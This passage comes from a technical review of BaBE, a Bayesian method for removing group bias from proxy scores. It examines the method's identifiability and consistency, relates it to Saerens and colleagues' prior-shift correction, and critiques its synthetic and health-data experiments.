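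Binkyte and colleagues note that the estimate is unique if the bias matrix, the table of P[Z | E, S] for one group, is invertible. In an invertible matrix no row is a weighted combination of the others, so two different distributions of E can't produce the same distribution of Z. The matrix for group 0 in the college example is invertible, whereas the one above is not. (Neither are the matrices in BaBE's synthetic experiments.)

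An invertible matrix guarantees a single answer if every proxy value occurs in the group's data, but it may not if some values are missing. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi showed this in 2025 with an invertible matrix for the values 1, 2 and 3 that keeps the true value with probability 0.10 and replaces it with each of the other two with probability 0.45. If the observed data contain only 2s, every mixture of true 1s and 3s fits equally well.

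The 2001 proof that the algorithm converges has a separate flaw in assuming that the best-fitting distribution gives every value a nonzero probability. In the college example, score frequencies of 53%, 37% and 10% would break this assumption because the best fit is (0.53, 0, 0.47), with nobody at skill 2. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi repaired the proof in 2019 by showing that the likelihood still converges to its highest value. The log-likelihood is concave here, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower peak. BaBE's convergence proof cites the flawed theorem, but the repaired theorem supports the same conclusion when the estimate is unique.

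In this sample, the last step of BaBE can also produce an impossible probability. If the user divides by the observed share of 2s, 0.37, the probability that someone who scored 2 has skill 3 comes out as 1.02. Dividing by the share implied by the estimate, 0.376, avoids this.

### Whether more data lead to the truth

An estimator is consistent if its estimate approaches the true distribution as the amount of data grows. In the 2025 paper, which *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* published in 2026, ElSalamouny and Palamidessi worked out when IBU is consistent. The central condition is identification, meaning that different distributions of the true value always produce different distributions of the noisy value. It holds exactly when the matrix has as many linearly independent columns as there are true values. For example, a pass/fail test cannot identify a distribution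 over three skill levels.

Identification is necessary for consistency, and it is sufficient when the log-likelihood of an observation varies continuously with the distribution and stays within suitable bounds. A finite matrix without zeros meets both conditions. The college's matrix has zeros, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the estimate still approaches the true distribution because the matrix is invertible and the score shares converge.

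A unique best fit in one data set doesn't prove that the estimator is consistent. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi give a mechanism that treats the values 1 and 3 identically but usually reports 2 correctly. If every report is 2, the only best fit is that everyone's true value is 2. Once reports of 1 and 3 appear, more data can't determine how many people have each of those two values.

In such a case, IBU can still estimate the combined share of the values that the mechanism treats identically. This may be enough for BaBE if those values are on the same side of the decision threshold, since Method 2 doesn't need to distinguish between them.

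Their experimental counterexample to the 2001 claim uses check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service. They divided part of San Francisco into 25 cells, added noise to the locations and restricted the reports to 16 cells. The frequencies of 16 reported cells can't determine the shares of check-ins in all 25 original cells, so IBU could end at several different maps even with the exact distribution that infinitely many reports would produce.

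Matrix inversion, the simpler alternative to IBU, multiplies the observed shares by the inverse of the matrix. It gives the same answer as IBU whenever the result is a valid distribution, but with the college's scores of 53%, 37% and 10%, it gives a share of −15% at skill 2. One remedy is to set negative shares to zero and rescale the rest, which here gives (0.57, 0, 0.43) instead of IBU's (0.53, 0, 0.47). Another is to pick the nearest valid distribution.

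ElSalamouny and Palamidessi found that the choice between inversion and IBU matters little for randomised response but a great deal for geometric noise, which is more likely to produce values close to the true one. In one experiment on people's ages, inversion needed about 3.2 million records to reach the accuracy that IBU reached with 1,000. A test that usually lowers scores by a small amount is closer to geometric noise, which supports BaBE's use of IBU. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi cite BaBE as a use of IBU to remove bias from training data, but their experiments concern privacy noise and don't test BaBE's fairness.

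### The same update in machine learning

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) derived an equivalent update a year after Agrawal and Aggarwal, but for a different problem, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. A classifier may be trained on data in which half the patients are ill and then be used on a population in which far fewer are. Their procedure estimates the share of ill patients in the new population from the classifier's outputs and corrects each prediction accordingly.

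Saerens and colleagues divide the classifier's probability for each class by that class's share of the training data. By Bayes' theorem, the result is proportional to the probability of the observation given the class, and the constant cancels in the update. With E as the class and Z as the observation, their update is the same as BaBE's within one group. The two methods differ in that Saerens and colleagues start from the training shares instead of a uniform distribution and don't split the data by a sensitive attribute. The FAccT paper on BaBE doesn't cite them, and BaBE's contribution is applying the update to each group's hidden quality rather than the update itself.

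Saerens and colleagues tested their procedure on three medical data sets, using neural networks trained on equal numbers of each class. One class made up 20% of the test data. On the diabetes data, the procedure estimated this share at 24.8% and raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% when they supplied the true share. Matrix inversion gave a worse estimate of 31.3% and an accuracy of 74.4%.

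Their version suggests a way to run BaBE without filling in a large table. A user could train a classifier on each group's source data to predict E from Z, then correct its outputs for the target population. This would also work with several proxies if their joint relationship to E is the same in both populations. But the classifier's probabilities have to be reasonably accurate. In an artificial test where the true share was 20%, the average estimate rose from about 22% to 24% as the training set shrank from 1,000 cases to 100.

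## Judging the experiments

Each BaBE paper contains one test on artificial data and one on health data. In both, the experimenters hide the true values of E from the algorithm and use them afterwards to check its results.

### The published synthetic test

For the FAccT version, Binkyte and colleagues generated data sets of 30,000 artificial people. They drew E, a whole number from 0 to 99, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30. In the source data, the mean is 40 for group 0 and 80 for group 1. In the three target data sets, group 1's mean stays at 80 while group 0's is 40, 60 or 80. Group 1 also grows from half of the population to 60%. People with E above 80 qualify.

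The experimenters redrew any value outside the range, so the actual averages differ from these settings. Group 0 in the source data should average about 44 and group 1 about 67, which makes the real gap about 23 points instead of 40.

The proxy follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends:

Z = 80 × sigmoid(E/10 − 5) + noise, for group 0

Z = 102 × sigmoid(E/10 − 5) + noise, for group 1

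Without bias, both formulas would start with 100, so the bias lowers group 0's score by 20% and raises group 1's by 2%. The noise has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

Binkyte and colleagues estimated the bias mechanism from the source data. They then removed E from a random 80% of each target data set, ran BaBE on that 80%, and used Method 1 to label the other 20%.

The experiments compared BaBE with the disparate impact remover, with naive Bayes, and with two ordinary prediction models, a linear regression and a decision tree, trained to predict E from Z and S in the source data. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the score is above 50.

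Two of the measures concern E itself. Distortion is the average distance between a person's estimated E and true E. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions of estimated and true E. It is the least total movement that turns one into the other, where each share of people is multiplied by the distance it moves. In the college example, sampling error changed the estimated shares at skills 1, 2 and 3 from (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) to (0.15, 0.50, 0.35). The Wasserstein distance is 0.20, because 15% of applicants move up one level and 5% move down one. A method can score perfectly on this measure and still be wrong about individuals. If its only error is to swap the estimates for two applicants with skills 1 and 3, the Wasserstein distance is zero but the distortion for those two is 2.

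The paper shows most results only as plots, but the directions are clear:

| Measure | BaBE | Other methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on E | Highest | Decision tree second |
| Accuracy on the decision | Highest | Decision tree almost level when group 0's mean is 40, worse at 60 and 80 |
| Distortion | Lowest | All higher |
| CSPD | Close to zero | Decision tree second; remover better than the raw scores; naive Bayes worse than the raw scores |
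| EOD | Close to zero | Raw scores close to 1; remover, naive Bayes and linear regression also poor |
| SPD when both means are 80 | Zero | Decision tree closest; remover and naive Bayes still unequal |

The Wasserstein distance between BaBE's estimate and the true distribution was also very small. The algorithm takes little compute. When Binkyte and colleagues ran it on a laptop processor, it needed 8 to 11 updates on average and took between 2.2 and 3.1 seconds.

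### Why the raw scores fail

The EOD near 1 for the raw scores follows from the formulas. A group 0 member with the highest possible E, 99, scores about 80.4. The paper describes rounding only for E, but if Z is also a whole number, no one in group 0 can score above 80, so nobody in the group passes under the raw rule. Group 1 members pass with an E of 63 or more, although they need 81 to qualify.

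Most of group 1's advantage comes from the change of scale. If the test treated both groups alike, a cut-off of 80 on Z would still admit everyone with E of 64 or more, because the sigmoid turns an E of 80 into a score of about 95. An institution using this test would probably notice it was admitting too many people and raise the cut-off. The raw rule combines a biased test with a badly chosen cut-off, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

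Accuracy on the decision can also be misleading. When group 0's mean is 40, only about 7% of the group qualifies, so a rule that rejects everyone in it is right about 93% of the time. EOD is more informative here because it is calculated only from the qualified people.

### How hard the test is

The noise is so small that anyone who knows the formulas can work out E almost exactly from the score and the group. In group 0, an E of 80 gives a score of about 77.2 and an E of 81 gives about 77.5, a gap of nearly seven times the noise's standard deviation. Cut-offs of 77.4 for group 0 and 98.4 for group 1 would therefore label almost everyone correctly. They would work in all three target data sets without any estimate of P[E | S], which is the main thing BaBE computes.

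Real proxies are noisier. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5 points, people in group 0 with an E of 75 would score only about half a standard deviation lower than those with an E of 81, and their scores would overlap heavily. The estimate of P[E | S] would matter much more, and so would the sampling errors that affected the college example.

Binkyte and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, BaBE was most precise when the mechanism was deterministic, with each value of E always producing its own value of Z. They leave a systematic study of how the mechanism affects the results to future work. A user would need that study more than any other, because the published test is close to the deterministic case.

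They also point out that BaBE did well even though none of the bias matrices from their synthetic data were invertible, which they intended as a realistic difficulty. The sigmoid probably explains this. With whole-number scores, group 0 members with an E anywhere from 91 to 99 all score 80. BaBE can't tell these values apart, but they are all above the decision threshold, so the ambiguity doesn't change any decision. A matrix that mixed up values on both sides of the threshold would be a harder test.

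The experiment also uses the same bias formula in the source and target data. It shows that BaBE can handle a change in P[E | S], but it doesn't test what happens when P[Z | E, S] changes or the user estimates it badly. Binkyte and colleagues argue that BaBE suits mechanisms from small experimental studies because Bayesian methods can work with little data, but each of their data sets has 30,000 records.

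### Whether the comparisons are fair

The disparate impact remover and naive Bayes aim at equal admission rates, and neither receives the bias mechanism, so BaBE should beat them on CSPD and EOD when the groups really differ. The third target data set is more revealing. Its groups have the same distribution of E, so statistical parity is correct, yet both older methods failed to equalise the rates.

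Binkyte and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the curved bias and built-in accuracy constraints caused it. The curve is an unlikely cause for the remover, because a rising curve doesn't change anyone's rank within their group. A full repair would have given both groups the same scores.

They also report that the remover lowered group 1's scores instead of raising group 0's, which left group 0 below the cut-off. This may come from the setting λ = 0.8, which repairs the scores only partially, and the way the software picks its target scores. The highest scores are about 80 in group 0 and 102 in group 1. If the software moved group 1 four fifths of the way down to group 0's level, group 1's highest score would still be about 85, so some of group 1 would pass and nobody in group 0 would. Running the remover again with λ = 1 would help show whether this explanation is right.

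Accuracy constraints are a better explanation for naive Bayes, which is designed to preserve the total share of positive decisions. If its labels came from the raw scores, that share was about 37%, but only 31% of people truly qualify when both means are 80, and only 22% when group 0's mean is 40. With those labels, the method would admit too many people in both cases, however it divided the places between the groups.

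The regression and the decision tree are closer comparisons because they learn from the same source data as BaBE. The linear regression does worse than the tree throughout, as expected when the relationship is a curve. The tree loses accuracy on the second and third target data sets, which supports the argument for learning P[Z | E, S] instead of predicting E directly.

However, a tree can also use the two cut-offs, 77.4 and 98.4, which don't move when P[E | S] changes. With enough branches, it should have kept nearly all of its accuracy on the decision. Either the experimenters grouped the scores more coarsely than whole numbers or they restricted the tree, but the paper doesn't give the tree's settings. A regression tree is also at a disadvantage on exact accuracy, because it predicts the average E of similar people, while BaBE with Method 1 picks the most likely value.

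Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex model might do better than linear regression, but say that it would take more computation and that the change in distribution might still reduce its accuracy. A classifier with the correction that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 would have been a stronger comparison, because the correction adjusts for this kind of change.

All the fairness figures describe the assigned labels. Nobody trained a model on BaBE's labels and measured the fairness of the model's decisions. As in the clinic example, a model without access to S can lose the whole correction.

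### The national health survey

The real-world test in the FAccT version uses 8,243 records from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which combines interviews with physical examinations of people in the United States. S is race (black or white), Z is chronological age (20 to 90), and E is biological age, an estimate of how far a person's body has aged. A person qualifies at a biological age of 75 or more, but the biased decision is based on a chronological age of 75 or more.

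They chose 75 partly because the racial disparity in biological ageing is largest in that age group, and partly because it is a reasonable age for checking for age-related disease or considering retirement. Black people in the survey have a higher biological age on average than white people of the same chronological age, so a cut-off on chronological age would overlook more black people whose bodies have aged early.

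No single value of E was likely enough for Method 1, so the experimenters used Method 2. BaBE brought EOD close to zero, while the remover and naive Bayes left it about the same as with chronological age. BaBE also had the best overall accuracy, with a clear advantage in group 1.

Binkyte and colleagues report only EOD as a fairness measure. They leave out CSPD as irrelevant under Method 2, but anyone with the true E can calculate it for any set of labels. They leave out SPD because the gap was very small, which they attribute to the survey's oversampling of minorities. That explanation is doubtful because SPD compares the two groups' rates, and including more black people doesn't by itself change the rate among them. The survey also oversamples people aged 60 and over, which could affect the gap.

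The paper doesn't describe a separate source population for this test. If the mechanism came from the same survey, the experimenters could have calculated P[E | Z, S] directly from the records, and the test provides little evidence about whether a mechanism can be transferred from one population to another.

Chronological age also fits poorly into BaBE's causal graph, in which E and S influence Z. The state of a person's body (E) and their race (S) don't influence when they were born. The body ages over time, so the arrow should run from Z to E.

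This affects which probabilities to reuse. Suppose half of the 70-year-olds and all of the 80-year-olds have a biological age of at least 75. In a town with 100 people of each age, 67% of the people who meet that threshold are 80. In a town with 300 people aged 70 and 100 aged 80, only 40% are. People age the same way in both towns, so P[E | Z, S] is the same, but P[Z | E, S] differs. In this example, it would be better to transfer the direct estimate, which Binkyte and colleagues advise against.

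The way researchers calculate biological age makes the problem worse. The survey variable uses the method of Klemera and Doubal, which combines several biomarkers based on how each changes with chronological age. The usual form also includes the person's chronological age in the formula. If the survey variable follows that form, E is calculated partly from Z, which accounts for part of the link between them.

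### The tests in the 2023 version

The 2023 version has an easier synthetic test with 20,000 records. Binkyte and colleagues set group 1's mean to 60 and varied group 0's from 40 to 80. They made the bias linear by adding a random, group-dependent multiple of each person's E to that E. They learned the mechanism from half of each data set and applied BaBE to a separate 40%, so the main results don't involve a new population. They report equally good results from additional tests in which P[E | S] changed.

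BaBE even beat the older methods on SPD in the main test. Binkyte and colleagues call this odd and say the settings probably conflicted with those methods' constraints. In their other experiments, the older methods did better than BaBE on SPD, as expected.

For real-world evidence, the 2023 version used the health records behind *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. The original records are private. Middlebury's *Replication Study*, a course exercise on the same data, describes the public release as a randomised version that preserves many of the original patterns. E was the number of chronic diseases, up to a maximum of nine, and Z was medical spending, divided into ten percentile bins.

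Binkyte and colleagues report that black patients made up 11% of those admitted to a care programme when the cut-off was based on spending. With BaBE, the share was 60% when one disease was enough to qualify and 75% when patients needed two. The researchers describe both BaBE figures as close to the truth.

These figures can't all be what the paper says they are. In the original sample, 6,079 of 49,618 patients were Black, or about 12%. Obermeyer and colleagues also found hypertension in 29% of the White patients' yearly records. If the release keeps these proportions, Black patients could make up at most 32% of the people with at least one disease, even if every Black patient had one, so a share of 60% is impossible.

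The numbers can't be admission rates among black patients either. Everyone with two diseases also has at least one, so the rate can't rise from 60% to 75% when the requirement becomes stricter. The same holds for BaBE's labels, because if Method 2 accepts someone under the stricter threshold, it also accepts them under the looser one. The figures could be such rates only if the paper had swapped them.

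The 11% is plausible as the black share of everyone admitted, but it isn't a sign of bias. With ten percentile bins, a cut-off of bin 1 or above admits at least nine tenths of all patients, so the black share of those admitted will be close to the black share of the data set whatever the mechanism. If the true and estimated figures were calculated in the same way, their closeness may still mean BaBE recovered the labels well, but the jump from 11% to 60% can't be used to measure the improvement.

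Binkyte and colleagues support their 60% with a similar figure of 59% from Obermeyer's team, taken from a correction in that study's data repository. The original article gave 46.5%, up from 17.7%. But Obermeyer's team was estimating the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score, who were enrolled automatically. A group that small can be mostly Black even when 12% of the population is Black. The BaBE experiment admitted everyone estimated to have at least one disease, so the agreement between 59% and 60% does not test BaBE's estimate.

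The 2023 version also reports a test on a modified data set in which both races had the same distribution of diseases and the mechanism was unchanged. The FAccT version drops all the tests on these records without explanation.

### Replication and reuse

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments or used BaBE on a real decision. Two later papers, one by ElSalamouny and Palamidessi and one by Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, mention the method, but each shares an author with the BaBE paper and neither repeats its tests. The code is public and runs in seconds, so it would be easy to repeat the experiments with noisier proxies and with the disparate impact remover set to full repair.
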